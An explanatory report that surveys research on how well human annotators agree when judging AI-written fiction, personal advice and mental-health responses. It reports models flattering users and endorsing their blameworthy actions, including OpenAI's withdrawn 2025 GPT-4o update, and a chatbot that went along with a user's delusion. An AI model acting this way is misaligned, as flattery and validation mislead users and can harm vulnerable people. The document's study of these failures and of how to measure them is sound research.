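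Ranking avoids differences in how harshly people score. Twelve of the writers ranked the three versions of each paragraph. They didn't know which version was which, and none of them judged a paragraph they had edited. The professionally edited version came first 65% of the time, and the unedited one came last 60% of the time. Three writers judged each set, and their agreement was 0.505 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. Three people ranking at random would average 0.33, so individual writers often disagreed even though the overall order was clear.

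*Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) found the same thing when three annotators rated stories by people and by three language models. The annotators' agreement was only fair to moderate, but their average ratings put the four sources in the same order on every criterion, with people first. Annotators who often disagree about particular stories can therefore still show a developer which of two models writes better.

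### Why some scores agree much better

Annotators in Feng, Wang and colleagues' *RAVEL* (2026) agreed far more closely. Two people scored each model-written text from 1 to 5, and their scores had a kappa of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.87. Feng and colleagues call the 36 annotators experts in writing, but they were graduates and students, mostly from the humanities and social sciences. LAMP's writers had more specialised training, so expertise probably doesn't explain RAVEL's higher agreement.

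The scoring guide is a more likely explanation. LAMP's writers knew only that 1 was the lowest quality and 10 the highest. Feng and colleagues' published guide for one task, filling in a missing passage, had annotators compare each response with a reference text that counted as a 4. A better response got a 5, and an acceptable but weaker one got a 3. A shared reference point leaves less room for harsh and lenient annotators' scores to differ.

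The guide also required a score below 3 for certain errors, including false facts, pointless repetition and switching between languages. People with different tastes in prose can still agree that a Chinese paragraph contains English words.

The texts probably also differed more in quality. Annotators scored nine responses to each instruction, from a list of models ranging from GPT-5.2 to a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop. LAMP's three models wrote about equally well, and small differences are harder to agree on. Feng and colleagues also included essays, speeches and contracts, which have clearer conventions than fiction.

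Finally, Feng and colleagues' 0.71 is for overall scores, while LAMP's 0.57 and 0.23 are for passages and categories respectively. As with the loan answer, annotators can give the same score for different reasons.

Nobody has tested these explanations separately. One could start by giving LAMP's writers a reference paragraph and having them rescore the same texts. This would probably bring the medians of 2 and 7 closer, but it wouldn't help anyone decide between "cliché" and "redundant exposition".

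A strict guide can also produce agreement about something other than the quality of the writing. Feng and colleagues' annotators had to give a 1 to any text that misrepresented a national leader, however well written it was, so two annotators who both gave such a text a 1 were agreeing on how to apply that rule.

Reliability also depends on what annotators are asked to judge. In *Spoiler Alert* (2026), five people rated the tension in six stories, and the ICC of their averaged scores was 0.92. In *CLIN* (2026), five people rated short Persian literary texts for qualities such as originality and emotion, and the ICCs of their averaged scores were 0.40 to 0.56. Averaging hides a good deal of disagreement. For a single annotator, the figures work out at about 0.68 for tension and 0.12 to 0.20 for the Persian texts. The gap may arise because tension is a narrower idea than originality, but the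 tension study used only six stories, and some were at opposite ends of the scale, which can raise the ICC.

For *CreativeInstruct* (2026), the same three students compared sets of short stories by two models. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.72 on which set was more creative, but −0.17 on which was better. With only 14 comparisons, the negative value may be due to chance, but the students clearly found it harder to agree on which set was better.

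Annotators' confidence is a poor guide to whether others agree with them. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of stories. Most rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, but their agreement was low, and one pair split them four to three. When one story was clearly better, all seven chose it.

### Stories with a known flaw

Researchers can plant flaws in stories, just as they can plant wrong dates or doses in chat responses, even though no reference book lists which comparisons are stale. *Help Me Write a Story* made three damaged copies of each of 326 short stories: one with two neighbouring sentences swapped, one with a sentence deleted, and one machine-translated into German and back ten times. With the originals, this made about 1,300 stories.

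In one story, a family on holiday asks a stranger to take their photo. The next sentence is "They obliged" in the original and "You hesitated" in the translated copy. An annotator would be right to object to "you" regardless of their taste in fiction.

Language models wrote feedback on the stories, and three annotators judged each of 1,920 pieces of feedback. Their agreement depended heavily on the question.

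| Question | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Is the feedback praise, suggestions or both? | 0.95 |
| Is it specific to this story? | 0.61 |
| Would it fix the planted flaw? | 0.40 |
| Would it improve the story? | 0.40 |
| Would it fix the story's biggest problem? | 0.33 |
| If the feedback calls the story perfect, do you agree? | 0.15 |

For the question about the planted flaw, annotators could see the original story, so they knew what the researchers had changed, but they still had to decide whether the advice would fix the flaw. If two sentences are in the wrong order and the feedback recommends "a smoother flow of events", one annotator may count that as a fix and another may not.

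Annotators also have to weigh a story's faults against each other to name the biggest one, and they have to decide how good a story must be to count as perfect. LAMP's harsh and lenient scorers differed over the same kind of threshold.

The answers to the last question also show that a planted change isn't always a failure. Annotators agreed 58% of the time when a model called an untouched story perfect, and 42% of the time when the story was missing a sentence. Many of the originals evidently had faults, and some stories can lose a sentence without harm. The models chose which stories to call perfect, so the damage in those stories may have been less obvious than usual.

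Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, dealt with this by asking people to confirm each flaw. They planted continuity errors, which they define roughly as follows. If *F* is everything a story establishes and *p* is one statement in it, then *p* is a continuity error when

*F* without *p* implies that *p* is false.

If a story establishes that a sailor never learned to read, a later line in which he reads a letter is a continuity error. To create errors like this, the researchers had a language model pick a fact from the first act and rewrite the story as if that fact were false. They then attached the original first act to the rewritten ending. A model filtered out the cases that didn't produce a contradiction, and at least three people judged each of the rest.

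The majority accepted only about 70% of roughly 300 planted errors, even after the filtering. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that readers bring their own knowledge and assumptions to a story. Readers can often explain a contradiction away, for example by assuming that a sailor who couldn't read in one chapter was taught to read before the next.

Continuity errors suit this method because annotators can check them against the story. *Lost in Stories* (2026) lists 19 kinds of inconsistency, including skills that a character forgets and changes in a character's appearance. Of LAMP's seven categories, only tense inconsistency is nearly as easy to check. Developers can use planted contradictions to test whether annotators read carefully, but an annotator who catches all of them may still be bad at spotting clichés.

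### Phrases that are a fault only in bulk

Some faults become noticeable only across many responses. The word "unspoken" appears in about 15% of LAMP's model-written paragraphs, far more often than in the published ones, though there is nothing wrong with using it once. Some of LAMP's writers edited more than 120 paragraphs and others fewer than 30, so one writer might be tired of the word while another had barely noticed it. Both could be judging accurately from what they had read.

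Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied the Mandarin construction "not X, but Y". Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did. The researchers classed a use as defective if, for example, it rejected something true or attributed a view to someone who didn't hold it. They classed a use as optional if it was correct but the context gave no reason to reject X, or the text had already rejected X.

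Only 1.3% of the models' 307 uses of the phrase were defective, but 52.8% were optional, compared with 33.3% of people's 33 uses. A language model assigned the labels before an audit, so the percentages aren't evidence of how well human annotators would agree. But if they are roughly right, annotators looking for errors would find almost nothing to mark, even though people who use these models every day may find the phrase maddening. Annotators would need to read a batch of responses from the same model to catch the problem, or developers could count how often the phrase appears.

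## How reliable are judgements of failures in personal advice?

Annotators agree well about narrow features of personal advice, such as whether a response tells the user to see a doctor. But they can disagree widely about whether the advice is good or safe, even when they are all psychiatrists. Users' own ratings tend to be biased toward advice that takes their side.

### Why bad advice is hard to spot

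Anyone judging advice about relationships, money or family usually hears one side of the story. In the loan example, the user says her brother never repaid an earlier loan. He might say the money was a gift, or that he repaid her by fixing her car. An annotator can check whether the response took the rent into account, but not whether it was fair to the brother.

The consequences also come later, and annotators rarely learn of them. If the user refuses, her brother may borrow the money elsewhere, or he may lose his flat and stop speaking to her. Even knowing the outcome wouldn't settle whether the advice was good. If she lends him the $5,000 and he repays it within a week, the advice still put her rent at risk. Annotators have to judge the risk as it looked at the time, and careful annotators can disagree about it.

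Bad advice can also be pleasant to receive. Someone who has fallen out with a friend may be glad to hear that the friend overreacted, even if an apology would have saved the friendship.

### Users reward advice that takes their side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied how often models side with the user and how people react when they do. The version published in *Science* in 2026 includes another experiment.

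One study used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster behaved badly. Readers had voted against the poster in all 2,000, yet eleven models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. Random answers would produce about the same rate, so this figure alone doesn't prove that models favour the user. But the models also endorsed users' actions much more often than people did on general advice questions, where the human rate was 39%.

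The Reddit voters also heard only the poster's side, yet they still found fault with the poster, so outsiders can sometimes recognise bad behaviour from a one-sided account.

The experiments compared sycophantic responses, which endorsed what the user had done, with responses that criticised it. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts in which Reddit voters had blamed the poster. In the second, 801 people were given the same conflicts, but some were told that a person had written the response. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

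The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the imagined conflicts, they also wrote a message to the other person. In these messages, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical response, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

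In the imagined conflicts, people gave the higher rating to the response that contradicted the Reddit verdict. The real conflicts are harder to interpret because nobody outside the conversation had judged who was at fault. Some participants had presumably done nothing wrong, and for them the endorsement may have been the better advice.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so participants may have enjoyed the sycophancy or only disliked the criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read "neutral" responses as endorsement anyway. Which explanation is right matters little for training, since a reward model would learn to favour endorsement in both cases.

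Paid annotators may not make the same mistake. The participants were judging advice about their own behaviour, or behaviour they had imagined as their own. Annotators judge advice about someone else's behaviour, so they have less reason to enjoy hearing the user praised. The Reddit verdicts suggest that outsiders can be stricter, but an annotator who tries to judge how helpful the user would find a response may share the user's bias.

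Annotators could check whether a response mentions the other person or considers their point of view, since the sycophantic responses were less likely to do either. They can check this without knowing who was right.

### What OpenAI's testers noticed

OpenAI had the same problem with a real product. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update four days later, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

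Most of OpenAI's evidence before the launch was positive. In its follow-up post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said that its offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small number of users given the update, in a test against the existing version, seemed to like it. It had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy.

OpenAI also had expert testers, who try out new models by hand. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway. It later wrote that these comments "were hinting at something important" (quoted in techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*).

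The testers had detected a failure without diagnosing it. Their instructions didn't explicitly mention sycophancy, and a feeling that something is off is hard to weigh against favourable numbers. If they had counted how often the model endorsed a risky plan without mentioning the risk, the company would have had a figure to compare with the favourable ones.

OpenAI's account is still weak evidence that testers' hunches are reliable. The company was looking back at a launch it knew had gone wrong, and it didn't say how often testers have similar hunches about updates that turn out fine. If such false alarms are common, a hunch is a poor predictor of failure.

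Sycophancy may also be easier to notice over many conversations than in one. A single compliment is harmless, and an annotator who sees only one response might reasonably ignore it, but a user who gets a compliment every day may notice the pattern. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users in training, and said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in this update.

### Therapists like the models' answers too

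Professional training doesn't necessarily make people prefer human advice. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) used 90 questions posted on a website where licensed therapists reply. Each question had one answer from a therapist and one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The researchers recruited 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists, and didn't tell them that a model had written some of the answers.

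Each participant rated both answers to each of three questions on how clear, supportive and respectful they were, whether they answered the question, and how much the participant liked them overall. Both groups rated the models' answers as clearer, more supportive and more respectful, yet 74% of participants said they would rather get help from a human therapist. Neither group was particularly good at telling which answers came from a model.

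These results reflect how the answers came across more than whether the advice was sound. The researchers had already checked all the answers for harmful content, so the study didn't test whether participants would notice a dangerous one. One statement participants rated was that the answer was "respectful, accepting, and not judging", which a sycophantic answer could easily satisfy. The models' answers were also longer and more positive in tone.

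The study can't show how well therapists agree about particular answers. The 23 therapists rated answers to three questions each, giving 69 sets of ratings for 90 questions, so at least 21 questions had no therapist's rating and few can have had more than one. The public gave 450 sets, about five per question. Therapists and the public can share an average preference even if individuals often disagree.

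### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested agreement by having three psychiatrists rate the same responses. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, drinking and ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. For example, one user says outright that he is drinking too much, while another says only that his after-work routine has become more elaborate.

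GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages. The psychiatrists rated every response on eight factors without knowing which model had written it, using a rubric that described each score from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Before starting, they spent 90 minutes going through the rubric, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

The psychiatrists still agreed poorly. The table shows the ICC for a single rater, Krippendorff's alpha and each psychiatrist's average score. For the two harm factors, a 5 means the response was harmless.

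| Factor | ICC | Alpha | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | −0.20 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | −0.01 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 0.00 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 0.07 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | −0.02 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 0.06 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.27 | 0.13 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
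| Active listening | 0.30 | 0.21 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores helps, but the ICC still reaches only 0.22 for boundaries and 0.56 for active listening.

Different standards among the psychiatrists are a simpler explanation for the alpha of −0.203 for boundaries than the one Jafari and colleagues give, which is that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others tended to score it low. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither had ranked any response above another. Psychiatrist C came close to this, giving 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries. The ICC for boundaries is low but positive, so the psychiatrists' scores must have risen and fallen together slightly.

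The responses may also have been too alike to produce a high ICC, since most harm scores were near the top of the scale. Both forms of ICC in the study count differences in how strict raters were as disagreement.

The psychiatrists hardly distinguished between some of the factors. Their scores for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, and B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90. A halo effect could explain this, although a response that could cause serious harm may also be more likely to cause harm.

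### Disagreement about suicide and self-harm

The psychiatrists disagreed most about the most dangerous subjects. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance of the three scores from their mean, which was 0.598 for responses about suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. According to the study's abstract, disagreement was highest for suicide and self-harm, but in its results the figure for hallucinations was slightly higher than either, at 0.602.

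These differences are fairly small. The gap between ADHD and suicide is smaller than the gap between scores of 4, 4 and 3, which have a distance of 0.44, and scores of 5, 4 and 3, which have a distance of 0.67. Some of the gap between the two topics may arise because a response about ADHD can rarely kill anyone. If all three psychiatrists give such responses a 4 or 5 for harm, they have little room to disagree.

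Still, it is worrying that the psychiatrists didn't agree more when the stakes were clearer. They disagreed most about a response by Grok-4 to a severe case of self-harm, with a distance of 1.14. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk and differ over how firmly a chatbot should direct a user in crisis.

Psychiatrists also disagree outside AI research. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of the main American diagnostic manual in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. The clinicians in those trials could meet the patient, while the three psychiatrists had only a short message and a single reply.

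### One response, three verdicts

Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist after the ratings. Psychiatrist A put safety first and began by asking whether a response could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether a response would lead the user to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold one might make someone close the chat. Psychiatrist C emphasised culture and circumstances, and wanted chatbots to state their limits clearly.

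Consider a user like one in the study, who says that his hangovers are getting longer, his work is suffering and his wife wants him to cut back. Suppose the model responds:

> I can see why you're worried. Try writing down what you drink, and keep at least three days a week free of alcohol. If you find that hard, a doctor can help you cut down safely.

Going by the interviews, the psychiatrists might react like this:

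| Psychiatrist | Probable verdict |
|---|---|
| A | Good enough. Nothing in it looks dangerous, it doesn't claim to be therapy, and it mentions a doctor. |
| B | Mixed. The steps are practical, but one sentence of sympathy may not be enough to keep him talking or get him to a doctor. |
| C | Inadequate. It doesn't say that it comes from an AI, and it takes for granted that he can see a doctor and that his family would support this. |

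For boundaries, A would probably give a 4 and C a 2. In the study, C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A gave a 4.

The average of these scores is 3, which in the rubric means that the response has a partial disclaimer and is mildly too directive. The response about drinking has no disclaimer, so a 3 does not describe it accurately.

The three outlooks don't explain all the scores, though. C gave the highest harm scores, and a 5 in the rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C saw the least harm, unless C read the scale backwards. C apparently thought the responses were safe but inadequate. Jafari and colleagues take the high scores to mean the opposite, that C saw more harm than the others did. B, who focused on engagement, saw the most harm, perhaps because B counted driving a user away as harmful.

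### Could the psychiatrists have agreed?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that better calibration could not resolve the disagreement. They argue that the psychiatrists understood the rubric but disagreed on principle, and that discussion could not uncover a correct answer because none exists. They also worry that a longer calibration session would produce agreement only because some psychiatrists gave in.

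The interviews support part of this. C knowingly applied a strict rule about disclaimers and was surprised that so few responses met it. C gave 92% of responses the same score because of this rule, so those scores weren't random mistakes.

But the rubric for boundaries was also ambiguous. Its description of a score of 2 combines two faults, having no disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. The drinking response partly fits both descriptions, since it has no disclaimer but doesn't diagnose anyone, and it mentions a doctor but doesn't state its role. C based their score on the missing disclaimer and A on the mention of a doctor, and both could cite the rubric.

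Developers could fix this by asking separately whether the response says it comes from an AI, whether it diagnoses or prescribes, and whether it recommends professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on most answers. They might still disagree about whether a missing disclaimer is a failure, but that disagreement would be visible and much narrower than an alpha of −0.203 suggests.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from missing information. B told the interviewer that raters have to imagine who is receiving the response, and may imagine different people. Researchers could add the user's age, history and access to care to each message, as with the date the rent was due, and see whether the ratings move closer together. The psychiatrists saw only single replies, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot would have asked about these details next.

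Because only one psychiatrist held each outlook, it is also impossible to separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person. C's scores may reflect a cultural approach to psychiatry, or C may just be a strict rater. If the outlooks caused the disagreement, several psychiatrists who put safety first should agree with each other more than with colleagues who put engagement first. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so we don't know whether they would give the same response a similar score again.

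Five-point scales add another difficulty because two people can notice the same weakness and disagree on whether it deserves a 3 or a 4. Clearer instructions can make a big difference, as they did when Nakamura and colleagues rewrote a codebook. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that refining the calibration might help.

The study is good evidence that psychiatrists with a shared rubric and a short training session may disagree badly, but it doesn't show that they always would. More data may never settle whether a chatbot must remind people that it is an AI, because that is a question of values. A developer can still choose a policy and ask annotators to apply it.

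### High averages don't show agreement

Other clinicians' average safety rating looks much more reassuring, but it doesn't show whether they objected to the same responses. In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (Badawi, Laskar and colleagues, 2026), two evaluators with psychiatric training rated 4,500 responses from nine models. The average safety score, which combines both evaluators' ratings, was 4.89 out of 5.

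Averages can also hide disagreement between human experts and LLM judges. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), three experts with psychiatric training rated responses to 1,000 conversations on seven attributes. Before comparing the experts with LLM judges, the researchers averaged the scores each model's responses received across all the conversations. Averaging removes much of the noise, which suits developers who want to rank models, but it can't show whether an LLM judge would flag the same response as an expert.

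### Yes/no questions bring much higher agreement

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) replaced rating scales with seven yes/no questions about responses to people with psychosis. The questions included whether the response validated a delusion, whether it challenged one and whether it failed to suggest professional help. Two raters judged 64 responses, making 448 judgements each, and their kappa was 0.80.

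Neither rater had clinical training. Three psychologists and two psychiatrists helped write the questions but didn't do the rating. The high kappa therefore shows that two people could apply the questions consistently, but it doesn't show that clinicians would agree with their verdicts. The researchers had also revised the questions that caused disagreement in practice examples. The kappa pools all seven questions, so it may be higher than the agreement on a typical question.

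Some failures were easy to recognise. One user said that green shadows were trying to kill him and take his magical powers. Llama suggested that he create a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical", which a psychiatrist would be very unlikely to defend.

Even yes/no questions vary in difficulty. Reese and colleagues compared LLM judges with the verdicts the two human raters had agreed on. The best judge matched the raters perfectly on whether a response failed to suggest professional help. On whether a response embellished a delusion, a majority vote of three judges had a kappa of only 0.34 with the raters. These results compare models with people, but people may also find embellishment harder to judge, because they have to decide whether a response repeats a belief or adds to it.

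Raters can agree even more closely when questions are written for a single prompt. Reese and colleagues describe a study by Moore and colleagues in which each message about a psychiatric symptom had its own yes/no question. Two raters reached a kappa of 0.96.

Mental-health professionals can also agree well when they use yes/no criteria. In *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected messages from Chinese speakers about suicide, self-harm and despair. Six professionals judged whether each of 800 responses from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 showed empathy, offered sound ways to manage emotions, explored the user's concerns, checked for danger and pointed to other help. Kappa was 0.70 on a subset that more than one person scored.

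This is the closest comparison with the psychiatrist study, because the judges were professionals and the subject was just as serious. The higher agreement suggests that professional disagreement about crises isn't inevitable, though ICC and kappa aren't directly comparable. Experts had also refined the five criteria until they agreed on them, so they had worked through much of their disagreement before anyone judged a response.

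Applying the criteria still takes judgement. One criterion is whether the response *explicitly* checks for risks such as suicide. When a 13-year-old girl wrote that she wanted to hurt herself at night, DeepSeek replied that self-harm was a serious sign and recommended a counsellor. An LLM judge passed the response on this criterion, on the grounds that it had shown concern indirectly. A strict annotator would have failed the response because it never asked whether she was in danger.

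### What the narrow questions leave out

The people who write narrow criteria have to settle many of the contested questions themselves, and different researchers have settled them differently.

| What the response does | Counts in its favour | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests practical steps besides seeing a professional | Jafari and colleagues; Cai and colleagues | Reese and colleagues |
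| Asks the user to say more about the problem | Jafari and colleagues; Cai and colleagues | Reese and colleagues |

Some of this makes sense because the problems differ. Asking someone about thoughts of suicide can reveal how much danger they are in, while asking for more details of a delusion might strengthen it. But Jafari and colleagues used the same rubric for every condition, including psychosis. The psychiatrists in their study could give a detailed plan for someone with delusions a 5 for actionability, and the same plan could fail Reese and colleagues' test.

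Reese and colleagues also count a response as unsafe if it challenges or questions a delusion at any point. Yet they cite clinical guidelines that encourage patients to re-evaluate their beliefs and consider other explanations. If a chatbot gently asked whether stress or lack of sleep might explain the green shadows, raters could easily agree that it had questioned the delusion, even if psychiatrists disagreed about whether this was good care.

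Researchers also disagree about what role a chatbot should play. In their 2026 study, Badawi and colleagues instructed every model to respond as a licensed psychiatrist. Jafari and colleagues used a rubric that assigns the lowest score for boundaries to impersonating a licensed clinician.

CounselBench, by Li and colleagues, is a large collection of expert evaluations of mental-health answers. According to *CARE-MH* (Sprigler, Zhao and Ding, 2026), its criteria are empathy, specificity, factual consistency, harmful language, unlicensed medical advice and overall quality. It has a separate criterion for medical advice, whereas the boundaries factor also covered disclaimers and referrals. Its annotators also explain their ratings and highlight the text that supports them. If two clinicians give different scores, a developer can see whether one overlooked a sentence or both read it and disagreed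 about it.

Sprigler and colleagues used LLM judges to apply the criteria from CounselBench and two similar collections to the same answers. The models ranked in mostly the same order under all three sets of criteria. Where the results differed, the main reason was that the collections defined their measures differently, even when the names were similar. Results from LLM judges can't show how well clinicians agree, but clinicians' ratings of "empathy" may also differ depending on which definition they use.

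Narrow criteria remove some confusion, such as whether a response without a disclaimer deserves a 2 or a 4. But they mostly shift the disagreement about what a chatbot should do from the annotators to the people who write the codebook, without resolving it. A developer who has a policy can use the resulting judgements to measure how often a model breaks it, but not to learn whether the policy helps people.

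Researchers could have the three psychiatrists apply the yes/no criteria and then ask them whether each fault they found should count as a failure. If the psychiatrists agreed on which faults were present but not on which counted as failures, the narrow criteria would only have avoided the dispute. If they agreed on both, the rating scales would have been causing much of their disagreement.

The same approach would work for everyday advice. Annotators could say whether the loan answer mentions the rent, whether it praises the user without giving a reason and whether it addresses why her brother needs the money. They would probably agree on all three but might still disagree about whether she should lend him the money, since in some families it is almost unthinkable to refuse a brother. A developer could decide that the model should explain the risk and leave the choice to her. Annotators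 could then apply that rule consistently, although a user who wanted a straight answer might still give the response a thumbs-down.

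## Does reliability really differ between domains?

Two students who scored fiction, essays and contracts reached a kappa of 0.71, while three psychiatrists who scored mental-health advice for correctness had an ICC of only 0.20. The two studies differ in so many ways that these figures are almost useless for comparing the subjects, and they are not good evidence that medicine is more a matter of taste than fiction.

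Studies that apply one procedure to several domains are more useful. In these studies, agreement differs only modestly between domains and often depends more on who is judging and what they have to decide.

### Why figures from separate studies can't be compared

The choice of statistic alone can greatly change measured reliability. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians in Rwanda rate answers to questions from community health workers. For the same panel's ratings, the average kappa between two clinicians was 0.32, but Krippendorff's alpha for the whole group was 0.55. The kappa probably treated a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, while the alpha counted near misses as partial agreement.

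Measured reliability also depends on which raters a study hires. The kappas for different pairs of clinicians had a standard deviation of 0.21, so a study that hired only two of them could easily have reported 0.1 or 0.5.

Some researchers also remove disagreement before they measure it. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected scores from up to five annotators for each response and kept the three scores that were closest together. Scores of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5 would be reduced to 4, 4 and 5, which removes both annotators who thought the response was bad. After this step and further quality checks, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706.

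Other researchers have raters discuss their differences. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), pairs of Kenyan family physicians scored answers on 11 criteria and met to discuss any gap of more than one point. A kappa measures independent judgement only if it is calculated before such meetings, because afterwards it partly reflects how persuasive the raters were.

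Kappa also depends on how common the failure is, which complicates comparisons. With 92% raw agreement, it can be 0.29 or 0.84. Training, scales and scoring guides vary too.

### Copy-editors looking for "slop"

*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* avoids many of these problems by applying one procedure to two kinds of text. "Slop" is a popular word for low-quality AI writing. The researchers asked 19 people in fields such as writing, linguistics and language technology what they meant by it, and sorted the answers into seven categories of fault.

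Three copy-editors, each with 15 to 30 years' experience, then applied the categories to news articles and to short model-written answers to search queries. Models wrote some of the articles and people wrote the rest. The articles averaged 871 words and the answers averaged 55. The copy-editors first decided whether each text was slop, then highlighted and labelled the problem passages. All three judged the same 45 articles and 10 answers.

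The copy-editors often highlighted the same passages. Span precision was 0.64 to 0.80 depending on the pair, compared with 0.57 for LAMP's creative writers. But the researchers scored articles paragraph by paragraph, and a paragraph that neither copy-editor marked gets a perfect score. In the pair that scored 0.80, one copy-editor highlighted only about 14% of a typical article and the other about 6%, so they must have left many paragraphs blank, and part of their high score comes from paragraphs that neither marked.

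The copy-editors hardly agreed on whether a text was slop. Kappa was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs, and AC1 was 0.07 to 0.21. The researchers attribute the low kappas to slop being rare, but the copy-editors labeled 36% of articles slop on average, which is common enough for kappa to work normally.

More likely, the copy-editors had different ideas of what makes a text slop. In the news articles, factual errors, bias, irrelevance and padding all predicted the first copy-editor's verdict. Only padding predicted the second's, and no category reliably predicted the third's. Two of them could therefore mark the same sentence as padding and still disagree about whether the article was slop.

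For news articles alone, kappa was −0.15, 0.06 and 0.29, and AC1 was 0.12 to 0.42. Adding the ten search answers lowers AC1 for every pair, so the copy-editors probably agreed less about the answers than about the articles. This is somewhat surprising because the answers were short and mostly factual, but ten answers are too few to establish a difference between domains.

The faults that predicted a verdict of slop did differ. They were mainly factual errors and poor structure in search answers, but included tone, irrelevance and padding in news articles. Readers seem to apply a different standard when they want a quick fact than when they want an article.

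Agreement also appears to vary a lot between the seven categories.

| Category | Texts where at least one copy-editor used it | AC1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 31% | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Bias | 33% | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Density (padding) | 49% | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Coherence | 51% | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Relevance | 69% | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Tone | 71% | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Structure (repetition and formulas) | 75% | 0.15 | 0.13 |

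By AC1, the copy-editors were reliable about facts and unreliable about tone and structure, but AC1 also falls steadily as the categories become more common, as expected from the way it corrects for chance. The kappas are low for every category, and only tone stands out. With 55 texts, small differences between the kappas mean little.

Even the kappa of 0.18 for factuality comes almost entirely from one pair of copy-editors, who reached 0.51. The third copy-editor, who highlighted more than twice as many passages per text as either colleague, had kappas of 0.01 and 0.02 with them. Agreement seems to have depended more on who was judging than on the kind of fault.

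### General, technical, code and multilingual tasks

A much larger dataset shows almost no difference between subjects, though the way the researchers built it would hide one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had three to five annotators compare each of about 40,000 pairs of responses on a six-point scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better. Weighted kappa was 0.896 for general requests, 0.894 for science and maths, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for requests in languages other than English.

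The researchers had kept only the three closest judgements of each pair, as for HelpSteer2. If even those three were more than two points apart, they dropped the pair, on the grounds that it was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. If people disagreed more about general requests than about code, as one might expect because a program either works or doesn't, this filter would have removed much of the evidence.

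The annotators also differed between domains. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, code annotators needed experience as software engineers, and a separate company supplied the multilingual annotators.

The lower kappa for multilingual tasks may not mean that those annotators agreed less. They gave milder preferences, so their scores were less spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.70 compared with 2.04 for general requests. For this kind of kappa, roughly

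κ = 1 − *d* / (2*s*²)

where *d* is the average squared difference between two annotators' scores and *s* is the standard deviation. Solving for *d* gives about 0.83 for multilingual tasks and 0.87 for general ones. The published standard deviations are for averaged scores, so these values are approximate, but they suggest that the multilingual annotators' scores were at least as close together.

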